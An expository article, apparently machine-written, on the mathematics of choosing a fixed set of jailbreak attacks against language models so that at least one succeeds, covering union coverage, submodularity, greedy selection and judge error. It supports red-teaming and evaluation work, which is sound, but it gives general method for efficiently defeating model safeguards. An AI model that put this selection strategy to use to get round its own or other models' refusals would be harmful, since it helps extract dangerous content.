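# Choosing a fixed number of red-team attacks so that at least one succeeds: greedy selection, diversity and correlation

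## What is being chosen, and what counts as a success?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In AI it usually means trying to make a language model do something its developer wants it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The target is the model together with any filters and monitors around it. An attack is a fixed procedure for getting the target to answer a request it should refuse. Jailbreaks are attacks of this kind. A 2026 draft framework from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes them as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Some hide the request inside a story, some encode or translate it, and many combine several tricks.

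Attack techniques can be combined, so a red team soon has more attacks than it can run. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and counted over a hundred million ways to combine them. They built 1,500 of these combinations. Running them all with 360 harmful requests on four models would have taken more than two million tests, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

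The problem is to choose k attacks from the pool, where k is the number the red team can run, so that at least one of them succeeds as often as possible. "At least one" is the natural standard because a real attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In one tally from Gray Swan's public contests, only 2.8% of attempts succeeded (157,308 of 5.7 million), but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

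### The judge and the success rate

A judge decides whether a response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain phrases, or another language model given written criteria. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 or 0. They distinguish the judge from the true standard of success, which it only approximates.

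Automated judging can be a rough approximation of human judgment. Timm and colleagues had a language model score each response on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. They counted a success only if all the scores passed. The judge's verdicts matched the human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. It passed 2.3% of the responses that people had labelled failures and missed 23.6% of those they had labelled successes.

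The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which one attack succeeds. (The name suggests a share of attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues complain, but the thing being counted is requests.) Judge errors feed into it in a simple way:

measured ASR = (share of true successes caught) × (true ASR) + (share of failures wrongly passed) × (1 − true ASR)

With the FAR.AI error rates, an attack that truly succeeds on half the requests would have a measured success rate of about 39%. Measured rates for different targets may not be comparable even when the same judge scores them all. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two targets both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because most of the judge's errors are false successes on one target and missed successes on the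 other.

### Twelve requests and four attacks

As an example, suppose the pool has four attacks, A to D, and the test set has 12 requests. The success table has a row for each attack and a column for each request, with a 1 wherever the judge recorded a success.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8/12 |
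| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7/12 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6/12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6/12 |

Suppose k = 2. C and D together break more requests than A and B, the two attacks with the highest ASRs. A and B have 15 successes between them, but B only works where A already works, so the pair breaks 8 requests, the same number as A alone. C and D together break 12 requests, because their 12 successes all fall on different requests.

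The quantity that separates these pairs is union coverage, written F(S) for a set of attacks S: the share of requests on which at least one attack in S succeeds. The term comes from Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, who want researchers to publish it next to the ASR of the best attack, having found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the two. For the example, the six possible pairs give:

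| Pair | Requests broken | F |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 0.67 |
| B, C | 9 | 0.75 |
| A, C | 10 | 0.83 |
| A, D | 10 | 0.83 |
| B, D | 10 | 0.83 |
| C, D | 12 | 1.00 |

OPT is the highest F that any set of k attacks from the pool can reach. Here OPT is 1 for k = 2, and the only pair that reaches it is C and D, which doesn't include the strongest attack in the pool.

Nobody could work this out from the ASRs, because coverage also depends on how much the attacks overlap, and measuring the overlap requires results for each request. Two attacks that break 8 and 7 requests out of 12 could together cover anywhere from 8 to 12 of them, and two that break 6 each could cover anywhere from 6 to 12. Maple and colleagues complain that published papers often give ASRs for several versions of an attack without recording which requests each version broke, so a reader cannot reconstruct the union.

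Judge errors also have different effects when scoring a set of attacks instead of a single attack. A single wrong 1 in a column marks the request as broken. If a judge wrongly marked 2.3% of failures as successes, independently each time, then ten attacks that all fail on a request would still have about a 21% chance of producing at least one false success. Missed successes do less damage, at least on requests that several attacks break, because the judge has to miss all of them before the request is wrongly marked as unbroken.

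### What is random

Reading F(S) off a table is enough when the results are fixed and only the 12 requests matter. Usually the red team wants the probability that at least one attack in S succeeds on a new occasion. Defining that probability requires stating what varies from one occasion to the next.

First, the request varies. The columns of the table are a sample from a larger population of harmful requests, and F(S) is the chance that S breaks a request drawn from that population. If every column is equally likely, F(S) equals the share of columns that S breaks. The sample has to be good, though. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts from a published test set and found that only one clearly violated the OpenAI policy it was meant to violate. A target does nothing wrong by answering a prompt that doesn't violate the policy, but the column still adds to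 the coverage of every attack that gets an answer.

Responses vary too, since language models pick their words partly at random. The same attack on the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. In that case each cell of the table really holds a probability, p(a, r), that attack a succeeds on request r. If the target's responses to different attacks are independent once the request is fixed, the chance that every attack in S fails on r is the product of the individual chances of failure, and so

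F(S) = average over requests r of [ 1 − product over a in S of (1 − p(a, r)) ]

With cells that are all 0 or 1 this reduces to the count used above.

Repeated sampling can badly distort a table of success rates. An attack with a 1% chance of success on some request will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a real comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 tries per request and was credited with a success if any of them worked, while the older method got only one. In their own tests on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, the single-response success rate stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the sampling became more random. More requests had gone from essentially no chance of success to a small chance, and with 49 tries, many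 of those requests had at least one success.

They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 50 times each with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, with a different judge. A table of successes should therefore use the same number of responses for every cell, and if the budget counts queries instead of attacks, repeating a request should be considered for the set alongside every new attack.

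Finally, the target may vary, since a red team may not know which version of a model will ship or with what settings. In principle, the table can cover this by making each column a pair of one request and one target, which leaves the meaning of F(S) unchanged. But pooling targets can hide large differences between them. In the FAR.AI tests of July 2026, randomly assembled attacks included 63 that worked broadly in at least one risk area against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In a pooled table, most of the 1s would come from Grok and Gemini, so a set with high F might be useless against the other two models.

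The set S is fixed, because the red team chooses all k attacks in advance and does not replace one after seeing how another did.

### Covering the requests, or finding one attack that works on most of them

Much red-teaming effort goes instead toward finding a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most requests. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of the requests in a risk area, or 54 of 72. In the success table, a universal jailbreak is a single row of mostly 1s. High union coverage requires only that nearly every column have a 1 in at least one of the chosen rows.

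OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered separate prizes for the two goals, using a list of ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. The next versions favoured universal prompts more strongly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to five questions and only discretionary awards for anything less, and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the main prize to $50,000.

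There are good reasons to reward universality more highly. Anthropic's draft framework scores a jailbreak's breadth separately from how much it helps an attacker, because a technique that generalises can be used at scale and is more likely to cover every step of a harmful project. But a few narrow attacks that together cover every step also let the attacker complete the project, with a few more tries, provided the attacker can tell which response is the good one. An attacker can easily spot a refusal but not a confident wrong answer, and the framework gives a jailbreak a lower score when an expert has to sort its useful outputs from the useless ones. It also lets assessors raise a severity score when several jailbreaks are materially worse in combination, so it does not treat narrow attacks as harmless.

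A red team that mixes up the two goals can reach the wrong conclusion. In the 12-request example, a universal jailbreak at the 75% bar would have to break 9 requests, and the best attack in the pool, A, breaks only 8. A search for universal jailbreaks would therefore find none. The team might take that as good news for the target, even though two attacks from the same pool together break all 12 requests.

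Screening attacks by their individual success rates can also discard useful ones. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on 8 requests per risk area and dropped it for that area unless it succeeded on at least 4. This is sensible for finding universal jailbreaks but risky for coverage, because it will nearly always discard an attack that breaks only one request in ten, even if no other attack breaks those requests.

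### Search results and start-ups

The objective of getting at least one success is older than jailbreaking. Search engines traditionally rank results by how likely each one is to be relevant, which maximises the expected number of relevant results. Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, pointed out that this can work badly for a user who needs only one. Their example was the query "Trojan horse", which might mean a type of malware or the wooden horse of Greek myth. If every result is about malware, a user who wanted the myth finds nothing relevant.

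Chen and Karger instead tried to maximise the probability of at least one relevant result in the top n. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method stays fast as the collection grows, so they picked results one at a time, choosing each as if all the results above it were irrelevant. On 249 test queries, the share with at least one relevant result in the top ten rose from 79.1% to 83.5%, but the average share of relevant results within those ten fell from 33.3% to 26.9%. As with C and D compared with A and B, there were fewer successes in total, but they were spread over more cases. The results also became more varied, although the method didn't explicitly aim for variety. The ten results for "Trojan horse" covered five meanings, compared with three under the standard ranking.

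Investors face a similar choice when one big success pays for all the failures. Hunter, Saini and Zaman (2017), in *Picking Winners*, chose start-ups to maximise the probability that at least one would go public or be acquired. Hunter, Vielma and Zaman (2016), in *Picking Winners in Daily Fantasy Sports Using Integer Programming*, did the same with entries to fantasy sports contests. They warned that a set of entries with high individual chances can be worse than a set of slightly weaker ones if the stronger entries tend to win and lose together.

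A red team can run its attacks on a few hundred requests and count how often they fail together. A venture fund has to use a model to guess which companies will fail together, because it sees each one succeed or fail only once, usually years later.

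## Why does an added attack bring less as the set grows?

In the 12-request table, attack D on its own breaks 6 requests. If the set already contains A, adding D breaks only 2 more, because A has already broken the other 4. The increase in F from adding an attack a to a set S is its marginal gain:

gain of a given S = F(S ∪ {a}) − F(S)

Here S ∪ {a} means S with a added. A set function is submodular if an item's marginal gain never grows as the set it joins grows. To put that exactly, take any two sets S and T, where T contains everything in S and perhaps more, and any attack a that is not in T. Then F is submodular if

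F(S ∪ {a}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {a}) − F(T)

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, illustrate the idea with sensors that each cover part of an area. A new sensor adds less coverage when many are already in place than when few are. Union coverage behaves the same way, except that attacks cover requests instead of floor space.

### The proof

F(S) is the probability that at least one attack in S succeeds on a new occasion, so it is zero when S is empty.

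Adding an attack a to S changes the result only on occasions when a succeeds and everything already in S fails. So

gain of a given S = P(a succeeds and every attack in S fails)

A probability can't be negative, so F never falls when the team adds an attack. (Mathematicians call such a function monotone.)

Now compare S with the larger set T. Whenever every attack in T fails, every attack in S fails too, because S is part of T. So every occasion that counts towards the gain of a given T also counts towards its gain given S. Enlarging the set can remove occasions from the count but can't add any, and therefore F is submodular. The amount lost is

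gain given S − gain given T = P(a succeeds, every attack in S fails, and some attack in T succeeds)

Hunter and colleagues prove the same result for start-ups, where the event is a company going public or being acquired, and describe it as well known.

The proof holds whether or not the attacks succeed independently of each other. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 10% of requests. If they are independent, adding them one by one gains 10, 9 and 8.1 percentage points. If they all succeed on the same requests, the gains are 10, 0 and 0. If no two succeed on the same request, the gains are 10, 10 and 10. The overlap determines how fast the gains shrink, but an attack's gain never grows as other attacks are added to the set before it.

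An attack's success rate on the requests still unbroken can rise as the set grows, even though its marginal gain can't. D breaks 6 of the 12 requests, or 50%. C breaks the other 6, so once C is in the set, D's success rate on the remaining requests is 100%. D's marginal gain is still 6 requests, because the doubled rate applies to half as many. A team that tests new attacks only on unbroken requests may therefore see success rates rise, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

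### D's gain in the 12-request table

| Already chosen | Requests D adds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 to 12 | 6 |
| C | 7 to 12 | 6 |
| B | 10, 11, 12 | 3 |
| A | 11, 12 | 2 |
| A, B | 11, 12 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 11, 12 | 2 |

Adding B to a set that contains A does not change D's gain, because A already breaks every request that B breaks. Adding A to a set that contains B, however, lowers D's gain from 3 to 2.

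The inequality compares an attack's gain when added to one set with the same attack's gain when added to a larger set that contains the first. It doesn't apply to D's gains of 6 requests after C and 2 after A, because neither of those sets contains the other. It also allows a later attack to bring more than an earlier one. If the team adds A, then B, then C, the gains are 8, 0 and 2 requests, so the third attack brings more than the second, even though C's gain has fallen from 6 requests to 2.

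### Weights, averages and random responses

A red team may want to give more weight to more important requests. Suppose requests 11 and 12 count three times as much as the rest. D then adds 10 points alone (4 for requests 7 to 10 and 6 for requests 11 and 12) and 6 points if A is already in the set, so its gain still shrinks.

Diminishing returns hold for any non-negative weights on the requests. On a single request, the gain of an attack is 1 if it succeeds where everything chosen so far fails, and 0 otherwise. As the set grows, that number can go from 1 to 0 but never back. Multiplying each gain by a non-negative weight and adding up over requests preserves this, so the weighted total can't rise either. *Gap Detection* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making language models' answers less repetitive, uses the same step. *Submodular Functions* (2010) states the general theorem that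 the total weight of a union of sets is monotone and submodular for any non-negative weights. With a negative weight, the gain could rise as the set grows. If a request had weight −1, an attack that succeeds on it would gain −1 there if no chosen attack had already succeeded, and 0 if one had.

Averaging over targets preserves the property for the same reason. The team works out F for each target it might face, weights each by how likely it is, and adds them up. (Taking the worst target instead of the average does not preserve it.)

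Multiplying F by another score is riskier. Suppose a team scores each set by its coverage times the average novelty of its attacks. One attack with novelty 1 that breaks half the requests scores 0.5. If the team adds an attack with novelty 0 that breaks nothing new, the average novelty halves and the score drops to 0.25, so the function isn't even monotone. Yu and colleagues also warn about multiplying coverage by an average measure of how different the items are.

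Random responses need no new proof, since the one above is about probabilities already, but there is a neat way to turn them back into a table of 0s and 1s. Suppose that on some request A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2, independently. Replace that column with four weighted columns:

| Outcome | A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only A succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
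| Only B succeeds | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neither succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

B covers a weight of 0.2 on its own but adds only 0.1 after A. *The One-way Communication Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (2020) proves that this construction works for any number of items with independent successes. If the successes are dependent, the weights change but the argument is the same.

Repeating one attack also has diminishing returns. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical framework for security testing, gives a formula for the case where each try succeeds on a request with probability p, independently of the other tries. A further try after n earlier ones raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^n, averaged over requests. For a request with p = 0.5, the first three tries add 50, 25 and 12.5 percentage points. For one with p = 0.01, they add 1, 0.99 and 0.98 points, so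 the gains are small from the start and barely shrink.

### When one success is not enough

A red team that distrusts its judge might count a request as broken only if at least two attacks succeed on it. This objective isn't submodular. In the 12-request table, D alone gains nothing, since one attack can't produce two successes. Added after A, it gains 4 requests (7 to 10) by supplying the second success on each. Added after A and B, it gains only request 10, because A and B both already succeed on requests 7 to 9.

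This is a problem for greedy selection, which adds the attack with the largest marginal gain at each step. All four attacks start with a gain of zero, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the team picks D first, it can get at most 4 requests after adding a second attack, while A and B together would have given it 7.

All-or-nothing goals, such as OpenAI's prize for getting all ten bounty questions answered with several prompts, have the same problem. A prompt that gets five answers wins nothing by itself, but it wins the whole prize when added to prompts that already get the other five. The prize money is therefore not submodular, even though the number of questions answered is.

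### Attacks that work only in combination

The proof also assumes that whether an attack succeeds doesn't depend on what else is in the set. This can fail if the items are techniques instead of complete attacks and the team may combine several in one prompt. Two techniques might each break nothing alone but break 6 requests together. Adding the second technique then gains 0 if the set is empty and 6 if it already contains the first.

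The usual remedy is to treat each combination as a single attack with its own row in the table, as Timm and colleagues did with their 1,500. Coverage is then submodular again, but the pool is much larger, and the team can only choose from the combinations it has thought to include.

Adding an attack can also lower the total if running it changes the target and makes later attacks fail. Suppose a provider blocks an account after a crude attack that never works. A would break 8 requests if the team ran it alone, but none if the team ran the crude attack first from the same account. To keep the success table meaningful, the team has to start every attempt from the same state, for example with a fresh account and a new conversation.

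### Attempts that reveal information

So far the red team has chosen all k attacks in advance. In practice, testers often look at each result before choosing the next attack, and some automated tools do the same. *Red-Bandit* (2025), for instance, learns during testing which styles of attack work on a particular target and uses them more often, while still trying others. The team then chooses a policy, which is a rule that picks the next attack for every possible record of earlier results.

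When a team can see each result before choosing its next attempt, an attempt can be useful even if it never succeeds. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of four versions, and the team has four attacks that each work on a different version. It also has a probe that never gets a harmful answer but does reveal the version. The team can make two attempts. If it must choose both in advance, the probe is useless, and the best pair of attacks succeeds 50% of the time. But if it can run the probe first and then pick the attack that works on that version, it succeeds every time.

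Greedy selection would start with an attack instead of the probe, because at the first step each attack gains 25 percentage points and the probe gains nothing. If that attack failed, it would pick another, for a total success rate of 50%. With 100 versions, greedy selection would succeed 2% of the time, while the team using the probe would still succeed every time.

Golovin and Krause identified a condition, adaptive submodularity, that rules out such cases. It requires that an item's expected gain, given everything observed so far, never rises as the team tries more items and sees their results. The example violates this condition because the right attack's chance of success rises from 25% to 100% once the probe has revealed the version. If the condition holds and the expected gain is never negative, choosing the item with the largest expected gain at each step has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee,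 now measured against the best possible policy.

Independence is useful here, although the fixed-set proof didn't need it. Golovin and Krause show that the condition holds if the items' outcomes are independent and the value of what has been observed is monotone and submodular. In their example, again about sensors, the sensors now fail at random, and an engineer sees whether each one works before placing the next. One sensor's failure gives no information about the others, so it can't make any of them look more promising. Golovin and Krause note that, in this setting, earlier work had shown that the best fixed set also achieves at least 1 − 1/e of what the best policy achieves, which limits how much a team can lose by choosing everything in advance.

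The results of different jailbreaks on the same unfamiliar target are unlikely to be independent. Some targets are much weaker than others, as the FAR.AI tests showed, so if one attack works on an unknown model, others probably will too. Suppose a target is equally likely to be weak or strong. On a weak target, one attack breaks half the requests and a second breaks the other half, while on a strong target neither breaks anything. Before any testing, the second attack is expected to add 25% of requests. Once the first has worked, that rises to 50%, and the condition fails. The condition still holds for a set chosen in advance, because the second attack's gain, averaged over the two kinds of target, is 25% whether or not the first is in the set.

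Without adaptive submodularity, there may be no fast method that does well. Golovin and Krause prove this with "treasure hunting" problems, in which the results of some items together encode the location of a prize. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the fraction of the best policy's value that any fast algorithm can guarantee on these problems shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows. Adaptive submodularity also doesn't directly cover attempts that change the target, like the one that gets an account blocked.

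Seeing the results makes no difference in one common case, where the team attacks a single request, learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and stops at the first success. The team needs another attack only if all the earlier ones have failed, so its policy amounts to a list it could have written in advance. The policy succeeds with probability F(S), where S is the set of attacks on the list. Greedy selection also picks the same attacks with or without the results, because conditioning on the earlier failures divides every remaining attack's gain by the same number. This is true even when adaptive submodularity fails. In the 12-request table, for example, it fails for C and D because D's chance of success rises from 50% to 100% once C has failed.

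## How close does greedy selection come to the best set?

Greedy selection starts with an empty set and, at each of k steps, adds the attack with the largest marginal gain. On the 12-request table with k = 2, it takes A first, because A breaks 8 requests and no other attack breaks more than 7. Once A is in the set, B adds nothing, C adds requests 5 and 6, and D adds requests 11 and 12. Greedy selection then takes either C or D and breaks 10 of the 12 requests, whereas C and D together break all 12.

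Greedy selection can miss the best set. Here it went wrong at the first step, by taking an attack that overlaps with both of the attacks it should have chosen. But for any pool, any table and any k, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e of OPT, or about 63%.

### The cost of running it

At each step the team calculates the gain of every attack it hasn't chosen yet, so choosing k attacks from a pool of n takes at most n × k calculations. For a pool of 1,500 attacks, the size of FAR.AI's, and k = 10, the exact number is 14,955. Each calculation counts the 1s in one row of the success table, skipping the columns of requests that a chosen attack has already broken. With 360 requests, that makes about 5 million look-ups, which is very little work for a laptop. Most of the work is in filling in the table, which takes 540,000 tests for each target.

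If the table is much larger, the team can save work with lazy evaluation, which *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Minoux. An attack's gain never grows from one step to the next, so its last calculated gain is an upper limit on its current gain. The team sorts the attacks by their last calculated gains and recalculates only the top one. If its new gain is at least as large as the next attack's old gain, no other attack can have a larger gain, and the team selects the top attack. Otherwise, the team moves it down the list and recalculates the gain of the new top attack.

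Lazy evaluation saves no calculations on the 12-request table, because the team has to recalculate B, C and D after choosing A. If the pool also had twenty weak attacks that break one request each, plain greedy selection would calculate 23 gains at the second step. Lazy evaluation would calculate only three, since an attack with an old gain of 1 can't beat a current gain of 2. Both methods choose the same set if they break ties the same way. In the worst case lazy evaluation needs as many calculations as the plain method, but Dutta and colleagues report that it is often orders of magnitude faster in practice.

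Another shortcut is to look at only a random sample of the pool at each step. With 1,500 attacks and k = 10, samples of about 345 attacks reduce the total to roughly 3,450 calculations. The guarantee drops from 63% to 53% of OPT and holds only on average over the random samples.

### The proof

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published the guarantee in 1978, and Dutta and colleagues give a short version of the proof. The proof uses only the two properties of F from the previous section: adding an attack never lowers F, and an attack's gain never increases as the set grows.

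Let O be a best set of k attacks, so that F(O) = OPT, and let S be the set greedy selection has chosen so far. The main step is to show that the next attack closes at least 1/k of the gap OPT − F(S).

1. Imagine adding all of O to S. The combined set contains O, so its coverage is at least OPT. Adding O would therefore gain at least the whole gap.
2. Now imagine adding the attacks in O one at a time. Each one gains at most what it would have gained if the team had added it to S alone. So the separate gains of these k attacks, each measured against S, add up to at least the gap.
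3. If k numbers add up to at least the gap, the largest of them is at least 1/k of the gap.
4. Greedy selection takes the largest gain in the whole pool, which is at least as large as the largest gain in O.

In symbols,

OPT − F(S) ≤ F(S ∪ O) − F(S) ≤ sum over a in O of [F(S ∪ {a}) − F(S)] ≤ k × (largest gain)

Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap it started with. The gap is OPT at the beginning, so after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, and

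F(greedy set) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT

| k | Guaranteed share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.651 |
| very large | 0.632 |

The last row is 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The guarantee falls toward this value as k grows but never goes below it.

In the 12-request example, the gap starts at 12 requests, so with k = 2 the first attack has to gain at least 6. A gains 8, leaving a gap of 4, so the second attack has to gain at least 2. C and D each gain exactly 2.

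The argument also holds beyond k steps. After m steps, greedy selection has at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m of what the best k attacks achieve. Compared with the best 10 attacks, the guarantee is about 88% for 20 greedy attacks and about 96% for 30. A team that can run a few more attacks can make up for much of what greedy selection might lose. In the 12-request table, a third attack brings the greedy total up to 12.

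### A table where greedy selection does as badly as it can

The guarantee can't be improved for greedy selection itself, because for every k there is a table on which it does no better than the guarantee. An example for k = 3 has 27 requests and three specialist attacks, X, Y and Z, which each break a different 9 requests and so together break all 27.

Now add two generalists, P and Q. P breaks 3 of X's requests, 3 of Y's and 3 of Z's, for a total of 9. That ties with the specialists, so suppose greedy selection takes P. Each specialist now gains only 6. Q breaks 2 of the 6 requests remaining in each specialist's share, so it also gains 6, and suppose greedy selection takes Q. Each specialist now gains 4, and the third choice brings the total to 9 + 6 + 4 = 19. That is 70.4% of 27, the figure in the table above. (The example depends on unlucky ties, but giving slightly more weight to the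 requests that P and Q break would force the same choices.)

The 12-request table is a mild case of this. Attack A breaks four of the requests that C breaks and four of those that D breaks. A real pool could easily contain a generalist like A alongside several attacks that each work on one type of request.

### Could a better method guarantee more?

With a small pool, the team can try every set. Ten attacks and k = 4 give 210 sets. A computer can also check all of the roughly 560 million sets for 1,500 attacks and k = 3. But for 1,500 attacks and k = 10 there are about 1.5 × 10^25 sets, and checking them at a billion per second would take nearly 500 million years.

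This problem is NP-hard, like Chen and Karger's search problem. Hunter and colleagues note that it remains NP-hard even when all outcomes are equally likely, which for a success table means every column has the same weight.

A method that only gets close to OPT might still be fast, but there is a limit here too. Feige, in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998), proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage, by any fixed margin, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think this is false.)

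Feige's proof turns logical formulas into coverage problems, which can be written as success tables. Some of the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true. For the rest, every choice leaves at least a fixed share of the clauses false. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. A satisfiable formula gives a table in which some k attacks cover every request without overlapping. If the formula is of the other kind, any k attacks in its table overlap about as much as random ones would.

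The 63% comes from that random overlap. An attack that breaks a random 1/k of the requests misses any particular request with probability 1 − 1/k. If k such attacks are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which is about 37% for large k, so together they break about 63% of the requests. An efficient method that guaranteed 64% of OPT would therefore find more than 63% coverage in the first kind of table and never in the second, which would distinguish the two kinds of formula. Nobody expects an efficient method to do that.

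Feige's theorem concerns the hardest tables, which Feige constructed for the proof. A real success table may be much easier, and a solver that rules out large groups of sets at once may well find the best set and prove it is the best. The theorem only means that nobody can promise this in advance for every table.

Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyse a compromise between greedy selection and trying every set. It tries every possible starting set of q attacks, completes each one greedily, and keeps the best result. For k = 5, the guarantee rises from 0.672 for plain greedy selection to 0.747 with q = 1 and 0.822 with q = 2, but each increase of one in q multiplies the work by roughly the size of the pool. In the 12-request table, q = 1 finds the best pair because one starting set is C alone, and greedy selection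 then adds D.

For a pool of 1,500 attacks, q = 1 means running greedy selection 1,500 times. With k = 10, this takes about 20 million gain calculations, which is still far less work than filling in the table. The guarantee rises only from 0.651 to 0.688, but the team also gets 1,500 candidate sets to compare, and one of them may be much better than the plain greedy set.

### Checking the set that greedy selection found

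The 63% figure has to hold for every possible table. A team with a particular table can usually show that its set is better than that. The first two steps of the proof never used the fact that S was a greedy set, so for any set S,

OPT ≤ F(S) + (sum of the k largest gains among the remaining attacks)

In the 12-request table, greedy selection takes A and C, which together break 10 requests. Adding D would then break 2 more, and adding B would break none. OPT is therefore at most 10 + 2 + 0 = 12 requests, so the greedy set achieves at least 10/12 of OPT, or 83%. The theorem guarantees 75%. The team can calculate the 83% bound without knowing that C and D together break all 12 requests.

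The bound is more useful for larger tables, where the team can't check every set. Suppose ten greedy attacks break 250 of 360 requests, and the ten largest remaining gains add up to 19. Then no ten attacks from the pool can break more than 269 requests, so the greedy set is within about 7% of the best. The bound also applies to a set that someone picked by hand. If an expert had chosen A and B, the remaining gains of C and D would be 2 each, and OPT would again be at most 8 + 2 + 2 = 12.

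The bound can be loose when the remaining attacks overlap with each other. If ten near-copies each break the same 15 unbroken requests, the formula adds 150 requests, although together they add only 15. No set can break more requests than the whole pool does, so the team should also count that total and use the smaller of the two limits.

In practice, greedy selection often gets very close to the optimum. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studied which few benchmarks to run on a new language model in order to predict its scores on the rest. One objective, related to union coverage, credits each benchmark with its best match among the chosen ones. For k = 3, greedy selection averaged at least 98.8% of the optimum on each of four tables of real scores, while the theorem guarantees only 70.4%. The percentage is somewhat inflated because every chosen benchmark gets full credit for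 matching itself. These were benchmark scores, so the result is only suggestive for jailbreaks, but a red team with a small k can run the same comparison on its own table.

### Curvature

Another way to improve on 63% is to measure how much the attacks in the pool overlap. Curvature, written c, does this by comparing what each attack breaks on its own with what it adds to all the others:

c = 1 − the smallest value, over all attacks a that break anything, of [gain of a given every other attack in the pool] / F({a})

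If no two attacks break the same request, each attack adds as much when chosen last as when chosen first, so c = 0. If some attack adds nothing to the rest of the pool, c = 1. According to Dutta and colleagues, greedy selection reaches at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of OPT. This bound is 1 in the limit as c approaches 0, 0.79 when c = 0.5, and 0.632 when c = 1.

A single redundant attack is enough to reduce the bound to its lowest value. Suppose the pool has ten attacks that each break 10 requests, with no overlap. Then c = 0, and greedy selection is guaranteed to find a best set. Now add a copy of one attack. The copy adds nothing to the rest of the pool, so c rises to 1 and the guarantee falls to 1 − 1/e. Greedy selection still finds a best set, because once it has taken one of the two identical attacks, the other has a gain of zero.

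An attack can be redundant without being a copy of another. In the 12-request table, A is the strongest attack, but C and D together break everything A breaks, so A's gain given the others is zero and c = 1. Deleting B, the obvious duplicate, would leave c at 1.

Large pools will nearly always have this problem. In a table of 0s and 1s, an attack adds something to the rest of the pool only if it breaks a request that no other attack breaks. With 360 requests, at most 360 attacks can do this. If a pool has 1,500 attacks and each breaks at least one request, at least 1,140 of them add nothing to the rest. Curvature is therefore of little use for a typical red-team pool, and the bound based on the remaining gains is much more informative.

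Dutta and colleagues also describe the submodularity ratio γ, a measure for objectives that aren't submodular. It is the worst-case ratio between the total gain from adding several items separately and the gain from adding them together. Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the optimum, which is the usual 63% when γ = 1. In the previous section's example, where a request counts only after two successes, A and B each gain nothing alone but gain 7 requests together, so γ and the guarantee are both 0.

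### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem puts an upper limit on the best set's success rate. If the greedy set breaks 5% of the requests, no set of the same size from the same pool breaks more than 0.05/0.632, or 7.9%. So if greedy selection does very badly, the pool is weak or the target is strong, and a better choice from the same pool wouldn't help much.

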